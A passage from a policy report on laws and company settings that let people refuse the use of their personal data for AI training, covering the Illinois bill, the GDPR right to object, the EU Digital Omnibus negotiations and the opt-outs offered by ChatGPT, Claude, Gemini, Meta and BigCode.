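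Illinois Senate Bill 3180, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Privacy Act*, gives companies a choice between two rules. A company can turn training off by default and train on a user's data only if she changes the setting after learning that it will keep the training data indefinitely. Alternatively, it can leave training on, as long as it does not keep the training data indefinitely without her written consent.

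How much the bill protects people depends on what it means to "retain" training data, a term the bill does not define. Suppose a chatbot's maker trains on Ana's conversations and deletes the stored text after a year. If only the stored text counts, the company has complied without asking her. But the bill refers to the artificial intelligence itself retaining the data. If a court decided that a model retains what it has memorised, the company would have needed her consent.

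The bill covers data that people create or provide while using an AI service, and data that the service gathers from them. It would cover Ana's chats, but not the newspaper page or a purchase history bought from a broker. It separately forbids AI companies from passing users' data to third parties without written consent. It has no procedure for withdrawing consent.

Its enforcement would be much stronger than California's. Users could sue and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if greater, plus legal fees. Ana would not have to persuade an agency to take up her complaint, though she would still need evidence that the company had trained on her chats.

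Two bills in Congress have proposed a national opt-in rule. The AI CONSENT Act, which Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced in March 2024, would have required online platforms to get people's informed consent before training on their data, and the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced it. It lapsed when that Congress ended. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let individuals sue companies that train on their personal data or copyrighted works without prior consent. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

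The SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill, would override state law. If courts read the override broadly, it could displace Connecticut's disclosure duty and block proposals like the one in Illinois. If the federal law contained no right to refuse training, people in those states would have less protection than before.

### What a usable training opt-out must define

The simplest definition of training is any use of personal data to adjust a model's weights. It covers both pretraining and fine-tuning, so a company cannot avoid it by relabelling one as the other. A commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to exclude fine-tuning, arguing that rules should not govern "companies' back-end internal operations". That exclusion would defeat much of the purpose of a right to refuse training on Ana's chats, because conversations are particularly useful for fine-tuning.

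A right to refuse training needs specific wording for learning from feedback. When Ana marks an answer as unhelpful, the developer can use her rating to train a separate model that scores answers, then use the scores to train the chatbot. The rating reveals little about her, but the attached conversation may mention her illness. A right limited to the model that the public uses would not cover the scoring model. The definition should also cover text derived from her data, such as another model's summary of her chats, if it still relates to her.

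An opt-out from training would not stop a chatbot from searching the web while it answers a question, reading the newspaper's page and repeating what it finds about Ana. This process, called retrieval, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate right to refuse retrieval would be easier to honour, because the company can stop fetching a page without altering a model. Separate rights would also suit Ana if she wants the chatbot to look up her earlier conversations but doesn't want the company to train on them.

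A drafter must then decide which models the right covers. California's draft was based on what a model could do, which exposed it to the objection about theoretical uses. An intent test, like the one in the final risk assessment rule, lets the developer of a general-purpose chatbot avoid the duty by saying it has no plans to make hiring decisions. Under either test, Ana's right depends on facts about the technology that she cannot see. A right that applies whenever a company trains on her personal data avoids this problem, but it also covers many harmless systems, such as a shop's model for predicting umbrella demand.

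A law's start date could apply to when the company collected the data, when it trains on it, or when the person refuses. If the law covers only data collected after it takes effect, the social network can keep training on ten years of Ana's old posts. The Illinois bill restricts training from January 2027 and does not exempt older data, so it appears to cover a new training run that uses old chats.

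Refusals that arrive during training need a rule as well. Dincer and her co-signatories note that training one version of a chatbot can take several months, so California's 15-day limit would have required a developer to find and remove Ana's text partway through. A developer could more easily check its list of refusals when it assembles each dataset and again before fine-tuning, but someone who refused the day after a check would have to wait for the next one.

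Some exceptions are reasonable. For example, banks train fraud detectors on past transactions, and fraudsters would be among the first to opt out. An exception for fraud and security could let a bank use those records to train its fraud detector but not a general chatbot. An exception for improving services, however, would cover nearly all training. Drafters must also decide whether a company can refuse a request because its own interests outweigh the consumer's. The existing right to opt out of data sales does not allow this, and neither would the "unconditional" right to object that the EU is considering. Alabama's new privacy law exempts models from which nobody can extract personal data.

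The hardest choice is how to treat models that already exist. The Chamber argued that opt-outs apply only to future processing, and asked the agency to delete the clause on data that a company had already processed. A right that covers only future training is the easiest to honour, but the drafter must still say whether a version built on last year's weights counts as a new model. A stricter law could require developers to retire old models by a fixed date, or to start again from weights not trained on the refused data. That would cost far more, and it would not recall copies of the weights that others had already downloaded. If a law covers only future training, the opt-out notice should tell Ana that her refusal will not change existing models, so she knows to refuse before she starts typing.

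## The right to object to training in European law

California's sale opt-out does not cover a company's own training because the data never changes hands. The GDPR applies even without a transfer because it governs "processing", which Article 4 defines as any operation on personal data, including collecting, storing and using it. A social network that assembles Ana's posts into a training set is processing them, so it needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 before it starts.

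Suppose again that Ana lives in Dublin. The GDPR then covers all four of her routes. It has no general exemption for public information, so a developer must be able to justify copying the newspaper page that names her. It also binds public bodies and non-profit institutes, which California's act leaves out. A developer based outside Europe must comply when its processing relates to services it offers to people in the EU, but it might argue that copying a page about someone who has never used its chatbot is unrelated to those services.

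How Ana can refuse depends on which legal ground the network chooses. If it asks for consent, it cannot train on her posts until she agrees, and she can withdraw her consent later. If it claims that training is necessary to perform its contract with her, she has no right to object, but it will struggle to show that running a social network requires training a general-purpose model. Developers therefore often rely on legitimate interest, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*, and that ground gives her a right to object.

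### Two kinds of objection

The ordinary objection in Article 21 depends on the person's situation, like the one Ana made because a former colleague was harassing her. The network may then continue only if it has "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, or if it needs the data for a legal claim, so the interest that first justified the processing may not be enough. The network has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. In the meantime, Article 18 lets her demand that it store her data without using it, which matters if a training run is about to begin.

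The right to object to direct marketing is absolute, with no weighing of interests. Article 21 does not mention AI, so an objection to training is an ordinary one. An ordinary objection must rest on reasons particular to the person, which suits training poorly because most people's reasons for refusing it are general. Ana may dislike a company building a product out of her holiday posts, as many other users do. On a strict reading, the network could reject her objection because nothing about her situation sets her apart.

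A company will also seldom have compelling grounds for keeping Ana's posts, because a model trained on billions of documents hardly needs those of any one person. Companies worry more that many people will object at once, but under the article, each objection is weighed separately. If companies would lose most contested cases anyway, requiring reasons mainly adds paperwork and discourages people from objecting, which is a good argument for treating training like marketing.

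There are also arguments against an absolute right. Removing people from training data can make a model worse for others, as the California Chamber of Commerce warned, whereas nobody else is affected when a shop stops sending Ana advertisements. An absolute right would also let a politician demand that developers leave out newspaper reports of her corruption trial. And a shop can delete a name from a mailing list in seconds, but a developer that copied a newspaper page mentioning Ana must first find the page and work out which Ana it concerns.

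An absolute right therefore suits Ana's chats and posts better than the newspaper page, because she wrote them herself and the company knows they are hers. A law could also make the right absolute before training and weigh only the objections that arrive afterwards, when honouring them might mean altering a model.

### Legitimate interest and the opt-out as a safeguard

A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass a three-step test before it processes personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how the test applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator.

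The company first identifies an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. It then shows that the processing is necessary. If the social network could build an equally good model from text without names, or from fewer posts, it must do so. Finally, it balances its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. The Board considers how sensitive the data is, how its use might harm people, and what they could reasonably expect. A mention of AI in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean that people expect their data to be used to train a model.

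A company that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards, and the Board suggested several that make it easier for people to refuse. A developer can wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights. It can offer an unconditional opt-out from the outset, which the Board described as going beyond Article 21. It can erase data on request even where the GDPR does not require it to. For data copied from the web, it can keep a list of people who have asked it not to collect their data from particular sites, including those who ask before it has collected anything.

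The Board also warned that measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards, so honouring the ordinary right to object does not help a company in the balancing test. An unconditional opt-out does help, which gives companies a reason to offer one voluntarily.

A weakness of this approach is that the opt-out counts in favour of processing everyone's data, including that of people who never hear of the opt-out. The chatbot's maker can message Ana about training, but the developer that copied the newspaper page usually has no address for her. An opt-out list on that developer's website helps only people who already suspect that their names are in the data.

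The Board left national regulators to decide the outcome of the test case by case. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes relying on legitimate interest for AI as often challenging in practice, even though regulators have accepted that developing AI can qualify.

### Meta's training on European posts

The best-known dispute concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In the spring of 2024 it told European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts and photographs, including ones many years old. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, and users could object through a form that asked them to explain how the processing affected them, as Article 21 permits. The Vienna privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed consent.

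Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead privacy regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. It asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan. The Commission then asked the Board for the opinion on AI models, so that regulators in different countries would apply the same test.

In April 2025 Meta announced that on 27 May it would start training on adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its AI assistant, but not on private messages between friends. It notified users, linked to a simpler objection form and promised to honour every objection, including those it had received in 2024. In effect, Meta offered the kind of unconditional opt-out that the Board had described. On 21 May the Irish regulator listed the improvements Meta had made at its request, including longer notice, a better form and filters on the training data.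 It did not block the training, but it required Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards worked.

Meta warned that it might still process information about people who objected, for example if someone else mentioned them in a post. If Ana objected and her sister did not, the sister's public post about Ana's divorce could still go into the training set. Someone who objected in July could keep her own posts out of later training, but Meta had already been free to use them for six weeks.

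A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training before it began. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted Meta's interest as legitimate and found that no less intrusive means would work equally well, because a model needs large amounts of data and Meta could not fully anonymise it without losing the benefit. In balancing the interests, the court relied on the fact that the posts were already public and open to search engines, that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could keep their posts out of the training by objecting or by making them private.

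The opt-out was part of the reason the court allowed training without consent. The court's reasoning is strongest for active users, who received the notice, and weaker for people who had stopped logging in or never had an account.

The court also considered health data and other sensitive categories, which public posts inevitably contain and which the GDPR normally forbids companies to process without a specific exception. It reasoned that when posts incidentally include such data about other people, the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for its removal. This puts the burden on someone like Ana, who may not know that a neighbour has posted about her diabetes. The consumer organisation also argued that Meta was combining data from two services in breach of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms. The court disagreed because Meta was not linking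 one user's data across the services.

The court ruled in interim proceedings after only a summary review, so the Court of Justice of the EU or a full trial could still reach a different result. Hamburg's data protection authority had considered an emergency order against Meta, but decided on 27 May that an isolated German procedure was the wrong way to settle a European disagreement. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the matter was no longer urgent, so that ruling adds little on whether the training was lawful.

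### The "unconditional" right in the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, tried to settle the matter with its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, a package of proposed amendments to the EU's digital rules. One amendment would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, letting companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, unless another law required consent or the person's interests outweighed theirs. In return, companies would have to provide safeguards, including an "unconditional right to object".

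The draft was unclear about whether that right was compulsory. The law firm William Fry's comparison of the old and new texts, *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), treats it as a requirement, but a working paper from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, describes the safeguards as a non-exhaustive list. The draft introduced them with "such as", so a company might have argued that it could choose others.

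A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, added to the doubt by listing the unconditional right among the things to consider when balancing interests. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reprints this recital. On that reading, a company that did not offer the right would have a weaker case at the third step, but would not automatically break the law. The recital also mentions respecting technical signals by which a service limits AI training on its content. Such a signal could protect the newspaper's page, but the newspaper, not Ana, would decide whether to use it.

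Neither passage explained what an objection would achieve after training. That depends partly on whether a trained model still counts as containing the objector's data, and the European Data Protection Board has a separate anonymity test for deciding this.

The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. They considered the new article unnecessary because companies could already rely on legitimate interest. If lawmakers kept it, the regulators wanted more clarity on the interest assessment and the right to object, as well as better transparency, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

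National governments at first went further than the regulators. Their first draft in the Council dropped several of the Commission's other changes to the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this shift in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In the second draft, dated 15 April, governments explicitly opposed Article 88c, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The May draft also left the article out. Technology associations protested in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* that governments were undermining the package.

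Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and a leaked draft in September restored the provision as Article 88bis, about five months after Agence Europe had reported it "definitively" dropped. ETUCE, Europe's federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that this draft had removed the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. Some governments also pressed for a right to object, and the Presidency then inserted one under Article 21 (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but adopted the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

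The mandate keeps the Commission's permission for AI but replaces the "unconditional" right to object with the existing one. Its Article 88bis refers back to Article 21, under which Ana must give reasons and a company with compelling grounds can refuse. The mandate does not stop a company from offering a stronger right to object, as Meta did.

| Version | Must Ana give a reason? | Can the company refuse? |
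|---|---|---|
| Article 21, ordinary objection (in force) | Yes | Yes, on compelling grounds |
| Article 21, direct marketing (in force) | No | No |
| Commission's Article 88c (November 2025) | No | No, if the right is compulsory |
| Council drafts of April and May 2026, with no AI article | Yes, as in current law | Yes, as in current law |
| Council mandate, Article 88bis (October 2026) | Yes | Yes, on compelling grounds |

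The reference to Article 21 may still have a small effect. noyb, in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), dismisses it as an empty safeguard because the right to object applies anyway. noyb is correct about training under legitimate interest, which is the usual case. But the right currently covers only legitimate interest and tasks in the public interest, and Cornelißen reads the mandate as extending it to AI processing on any legal ground. If Cornelißen is right, a company that trained on Ana's chats under a contract would have to consider her objection, which it can ignore today.

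### What the mandate does to Ana's other routes

Two other parts of the mandate affect how far an objection reaches. The first is a proposed Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. Suppose a broker replaces Ana's name with a number and sells her purchase history to an AI developer. If the developer cannot work out who she is, the GDPR would not apply to its copy, and she could not object to the developer's use of it. She could still object to the broker's sale if she found out in time, because the broker can identify her and the sale is still processing of her personal data.

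The second concerns sensitive data. Companies could train on datasets that contain some of it by accident, but they could not collect it on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and prevent it from reaching third parties. In the February draft, a recital gave the example of a model that has memorised sensitive data and would need re-engineering to remove it. If the chatbot had memorised a passage about Ana's diabetes, its maker could block the passage without changing the model.

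The Council also deleted a proposal that would have required websites to honour automatic browser signals about consent to cookies and tracking. These signals would not have let Ana refuse training, but they could have given Europe a system like California's Global Privacy Control, and lawmakers might later have added a training refusal to it.

### The dispute over Article 88bis

noyb's main objection is to the starting point. Companies could use posts and chats from decades ago, and data about people who have never been their customers, without asking anyone. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". He argues that it would mostly help large American companies, which hold the most data, and that European firms have neither the data nor the capital to compete with them.

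Article 88bis relies on the existing ground of legitimate interest, and as Cornelißen points out, the balancing test belongs to that ground and stays in force. A company would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's interests do not outweigh its own. noyb therefore overstates the text when it describes AI processing under the mandate as automatically lawful, with almost no limits.

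ETUCE argues more carefully that naming AI development as a legitimate interest would create a presumption that it is valuable, which would tilt the balancing against the individual. This is plausible because the first step of the test would be settled in advance, and a regulator who found against a developer at the third step would have to explain why a use that lawmakers had specifically approved was unlawful in that case. How far the balance would tilt depends on the courts.

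Some governments also had doubts. According to Ströbele Romero, Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral and should not contain a rule for one technology.

Supporters argue that companies need to know whether training is lawful before they spend money on it. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) counts the Commission's Article 88c among the package's gains because it removes legal uncertainty that has held back European AI development, but warns that other parts of the package could bring uncertainty back. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) presents the AI provisions as a necessary answer to questions that the Board deliberately left open, and warns that the same regulators may interpret them narrowly.

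Developers do face legal uncertainty, since Ireland's regulator let Meta proceed while Hamburg's had doubts, and the Cologne ruling was only an interim one. That uncertainty supports a clear legal ground for training, but not a weak right to object. The Commission's version offered both the legal ground and an unconditional right to object, so a developer would have known that it could train on a person's posts unless that person refused. The Council kept the ground, which companies wanted, but dropped the unconditional right that people would have received in exchange. A supporter of the Council's version might answer that an unconditional right would shrink datasets, but that is a separate concern from legal uncertainty and needs evidence on how many people would use the right.

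### Germany's vote and the next stage

Germany most likely favoured the AI article but voted against the mandate for other reasons. noyb wrote that the Council approved the AI provision "with the support of Germany", while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany voted against the mandate, together with Austria and Estonia. Both accounts can be true because the governments voted on the whole package. noyb's *EU Member States plan "digital expropriation"* (September 2026) links to a German proposal to loosen the rules for AI, and Ströbele Romero describes Germany as the strongest source of pressure for further changes to the GDPR. Germany's reported complaints about the final text concerned trade secrets, the lack of an impact assessment and the waiting time before a website may ask about cookies again.

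The mandate is not law, and the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Two members with opposite views are jointly responsible for the file. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says there can be no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Their colleagues have proposed more than 1,500 amendments, according to Ströbele Romero. The Parliament's joint draft report of June largely preserved the GDPR's existing safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

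Negotiations between the Parliament and the Council cannot begin before the Parliament votes. Ireland's presidency ends on 31 December, so Lithuania, which holds the next one, will probably open the negotiations on behalf of the governments. The Parliament could ask to restore the unconditional right, using the Commission's proposal as a starting text. It would need to remove the words "such as" and decide whether the right also binds a developer that cannot recognise the person objecting by an account, address or name.

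## How training opt-outs work in practice

Neither California nor the EU gives people a specific right to refuse AI training, so what consumers can refuse today depends mostly on the settings that companies offer. Honouring a refusal is technically simple if it arrives before a chatbot's maker assembles its training dataset, because the company can leave out the accounts of everyone who has refused.

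### What the settings cover

Most consumer AI services train on users' data until the user opts out. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which tracks companies' published policies, listed 15 of 27 AI tools as training by default in December 2026, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Nine did not, and for the other three the default depended on a setting.

OpenAI explains its rules for ChatGPT in *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic explains its rules for Claude in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Google describes its setting for the Gemini chatbot in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and a separate setting for Search, Maps, Translate and similar services in *Find & manage Search Services History*.

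| Service | Default | What a refusal stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On for personal accounts | Training on new conversations | Conversations from before the refusal |
| Claude | The user chooses at sign-up | Future training on new and stored chats | Models already trained and training runs already under way |
| Gemini | On | Training on future chats | Chats that human reviewers have already read, for up to three years |
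| Google's search services | On for most users | Training on future activity | Past history, unless the user deletes it |
| LinkedIn | On | Future training on the member's data | Training that has already taken place |
| Meta's services in the US | On, with no switch | Not applicable | Public posts and AI chats, unless the user deletes them |

Anthropic offers the strongest protection for older data, because it also promises to keep stored chats out of later training runs. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that "new conversations will not be used", so a cautious user would also delete old conversations.

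Anthropic's default is less clear than the table suggests. In 2025 it asked existing users to decide by 8 October whether it could train on their chats. The switch in the pop-up was already on, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing it agreed to training. According to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

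Google began rolling out its search setting in 2026, and it is on by default for anyone who had not already turned off a broader setting, Web & App Activity, according to Tom's Guide's *Google wants to train its AI on your search history*. It covers typed searches and the images and voice recordings people submit. Euronews (2026) reported that it excludes Google Photos.

LinkedIn extended its AI training to the data of members in the EU, Britain and Canada on 3 November 2025, and the Dutch privacy regulator warned that the company would use data going back to 2003. Members who opted out before that date kept all of their data out of the training, but opting out later could not undo any training that had already happened.

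xAI uses posts on X to train Grok. X had turned on a setting that allowed this for its users, and many noticed only in July 2024. That August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court, and X agreed not to train Grok on public posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August. Without a court case, users could only turn the setting off for the future.

### What the switch does for Ana's chats

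Suppose Ana tells a chatbot about her diabetes in March, turns training off in June, and clicks "thumbs down" on a bad answer in July.

Suppose a user chats with an AI model in March, opts out of training in June and rates an answer in July. If she uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's promise not to train on her chats doesn't cover the March conversation. It covers her chats from June onwards, except the one she rated, because rating an answer allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. If she uses Claude, Anthropic will leave the March chat out of future training runs, but a model it trained in April keeps whatever it learned. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. If she uses Gemini, her rating gives Google up to 24 hours of her chats, including any files she uploaded.

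The feedback exception is easy to trigger by accident. A user who clicks a thumb icon to complain about an answer may not remember that the click lets the company train on a conversation she had chosen to keep private. The company could ask for permission when she clicks, or train only on the rated answer.

Safety review is another exception. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to train the models that detect misuse, even if the user has opted out. Google also keeps chats for 72 hours when users have opted out, and may have people read them to protect its users and the public. A safety exception is easier to defend, since someone planning fraud would otherwise opt out to avoid detection. But Ana cannot tell whether a conversation about insulin doses has been flagged.

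OpenAI also has separate training settings for voice conversations and for the wider working environment of Codex, its coding tool. In its Trusted Access programmes for sensitive work such as cybersecurity, it may train on users' sessions even if they have turned training off. People who use ChatGPT without an account must opt out separately in each browser.

Users can also lose features by opting out of training. ChatGPT users keep their chat history when they turn training off. Gemini's setting controls both training and saved activity, so users who turn it off also lose future chat history and some features, such as having Gemini look things up in their email. California bars businesses from penalising people who opt out of data sales, but that protection does not cover training settings.

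Some privacy protections make it harder to honour a later opt-out. Google disconnects searches from users' accounts before training on them, then keeps them for up to four years. This stops engineers from seeing whose searches they are handling, but if a user asks Google to remove their searches a year later, the company may be unable to find them in the training copy. The same is true of Gemini chats that reviewers have read, which Google keeps even if the user deletes their history.

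AI companies treat business customers differently from consumers. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic's training setting does not apply to its commercial services. Both therefore already run an opt-in system for businesses. A company that pays for thousands of accounts can insist on one, while an individual consumer has little bargaining power. Consumer chats may also be more valuable for training a general assistant, which would give developers a reason to keep the opt-out system for consumers.

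An opt-out is of little use if an update reverses it. A California bill, AB 2561, would bar apps and operating systems from undoing users' privacy settings without their consent. The state Assembly passed it unanimously in May 2026 (LexBlog, 2026). The bill would protect choices users have already made, but it would not stop companies from adding new settings that are on by default.

### A form that works only in some places

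Ana's posts are a harder case than her chats. Meta trains on public posts in the United States as well as in Europe, where users can object. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes users there who filled in Meta's form and received emails approving their objections.

Cole, whose accounts are American, could not find the option from the United States. It appeared when she used software that made her seem to be in London, but when she clicked on it, Meta told her that the form was "only available to people in certain regions". The same thing happened when she appeared to be in Belgium. She suspected that access to the form depends on where a person created the account. If so, a Californian who moves to Dublin might be unable to use it, even though European law would protect her there.

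The form's absence confuses Americans. PolitiFact corrected a widely shared post that directed them to a different Meta form, which only lets people report cases where Meta's AI has revealed someone's personal information in an answer and does not stop training.

Ana can still delete posts or make them private. Meta said in 2024 that it would not use deleted posts or deleted AI chats in future training (Axios, *Meta's AI feasts on user data*, 2024).

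### How many people refuse

Developers don't routinely publish how many users turn training off. California requires companies that handle the personal data of 10 million or more residents in a year to publish how many requests to opt out of sale they received, granted and denied. The requirement does not cover voluntary training settings. It also does not make a company state how many customers it has, so a reader who saw 200,000 opt-outs could not tell whether the company had 10 million customers or 30 million.

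Surveys suggest that far more people dislike training than opt out of it. In 2025 noyb commissioned a poll of about 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their data to train AI. noyb was campaigning against Meta's plan at the time, and people may object more readily in a poll than in practice. But even if the true figure were three times as high, most users would still not want the training that Meta's default setting allows.

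People also struggle to find out what they are opting out of. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information, so even a careful reader could not have learned exactly what happened to their conversations.

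Research on defaults explains why so few people opt out. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. People were considerably more likely to end up with an option when it was preselected, although the effect varied widely and some studies found none. It tended to be larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

Defaults can also reduce participation. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) tested cookie notices on a German shopping site with more than 80,000 visitors. When every box started unticked, fewer than one visitor in a thousand agreed to third-party cookies. A developer could fairly argue that under an opt-in, far fewer people would contribute training data than have no objection to doing so. Its critics could reply that an opt-out inflates participation in the same way. Neither the number who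 stay in under an opt-out nor the number who sign up under an opt-in reliably measures what people want.

### BigCode's opt-out for programmers

BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built a public dataset of code called The Stack and used it to train models that write code. Its tool, *Am I in The Stack*, let programmers enter a username from GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work, and see which of their repositories (project folders) were in the dataset. They could then ask BigCode to remove those repositories.

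Before training its second generation of models, BigCode announced the training on X, updated its opt-out tool and gave people until 20 November 2023 to opt out. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov et al., 2024) reports that 91 users and organisations did so. BigCode removed their 1,561 repositories, which contained 22,066 files. It had started with 3.28 billion unique files from 104.2 million repositories, so it removed about one repository in 67,000.

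The small number of opt-outs could mean that most programmers had no objection, since many had already published their code under licences that let anyone reuse it. But a programmer who did not follow BigCode or read about the deadline would not have known to check, so the figures cannot show how many people agreed and how many never heard about the opt-out.

BigCode's opt-out procedure worked well. A username precisely identifies a programmer's repositories, and because the dataset is public, she can check that BigCode removed them. BigCode also required anyone who downloaded The Stack to update to the latest version, though it could not easily see whether they did. However, a search for her username would miss code that someone else had copied into their own repository, and opting out did not change models that BigCode had already trained.

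This approach would be hard to copy for Ana's chats, because a company cannot publish them for people to search. It fits the newspaper page that names her better. A developer could let people look up which web addresses are in its dataset, and Ana could point to that page. Without such a tool, she has to find the data herself. Anthropic says it does not link personal data in its training material to particular people, which limits its ability to find one person's information. Someone worried about Claude's answers can send details such as the prompt, a screenshot or a web address, and Anthropic may decline the request if it has a lawful reason.

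### One signal for many companies

If Ana uses a chatbot, two social networks and a search engine, she has to find at least four settings to opt out of training. A browser signal like the Global Privacy Control, which Californian businesses must already honour as an opt-out from the sale of personal data, could replace them with a single setting. Her browser adds the signal, a short line with the value 1, to every request it sends to a website. The opt-out applies to that browser and, if the business knows who she is, to her as well.

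People can use the existing browser opt-out signal to refuse only the sale and sharing of their data, and the signal that browsers must offer from 2027 need not cover training either. Legislators could change this by declaring that the existing signal also counts as an opt-out from training. That would immediately cover everyone who already sends it, but some of them may object only to advertising companies buying their data, not to training.

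A second browser signal meaning "do not train on my data" would avoid that problem, because Ana could turn on either signal or both. Adding it is a small technical change. Passing a law that requires companies to obey it is harder, and without one a site can ignore the signal. Europe recently moved away from such a law when the Council dropped its rule on browser signals.

Even if backed by law, a signal would cover only companies that Ana deals with through her browser. It would work on the social network's website, because she is logged in and the network can attach her refusal to her account. It would not work in the chatbot's phone app, because California's law applies to browsers and not to phone operating systems. The data broker would receive it only if she visited the broker's own site. The developer that copies the newspaper's page would not receive it, because her browser never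 sends that developer a request.

To keep a newspaper's page out of AI training, the newspaper itself has to opt out. Website owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, and several AI developers let them block training this way. Compliance is voluntary. In 2025, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, began drafting a common vocabulary that would let a site allow search engines but refuse training.

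Website owners have used these tools far more than individuals have. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in one large dataset and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Ana benefits only if her newspaper opts out, and it might prefer to license its archive for a fee.

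### Meta's new business terms

In October 2026, Meta proposed terms that could have overridden such refusals. They would have let Meta crawl websites associated with a business account and use their content to "train" its products, among other purposes. According to *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026), the terms covered any business with a Facebook Page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel, even if it never bought an advertisement. The previous version, from 2024, had no crawling clause.

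The newspaper probably also has a Facebook Page. Even if it had used robots.txt to block Meta's crawler, Meta could have argued that the newspaper had agreed to the crawling by keeping its account. Heer (2026) pointed out in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* that deleting the account seemed to be the only way to refuse. People named on such websites would have had no say.

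A Meta spokesman said the update was meant to help the company find accurate information about products for sale, and was "not about scraping news sites". Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms* that, after protests, Meta postponed the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. The narrower terms did not necessarily exclude training, because Meta could still have used the content to "develop" an AI tool for advertisers.

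Ortutay and Ciobanu (2026) report in *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* that a Norwegian court temporarily suspended Meta's new business terms on 28 October at the request of 180 media companies, and that Britain's competition regulator opened an investigation two days later. Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that Meta then paused the terms indefinitely, saying it wanted to "take our time to get this right".

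The Norwegian publishers' association said the court had accepted that Meta was dominant in its market and that the terms were unreasonable. The British inquiry also concerns unfair trading conditions. Competition law helped the publishers because they depend on Meta for customers and could show that they had no real choice. Ana is in a similar position as a user, but she cannot bring such a case on her own.

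The pause does not affect Meta's older advertising terms, which still let the company crawl advertisers' websites, including for training, according to Southern (2026), *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. If Ana has bought a Facebook ad for the bakery, Meta may already have permission to train on the bakery's website.

### Whether companies honour opt-outs

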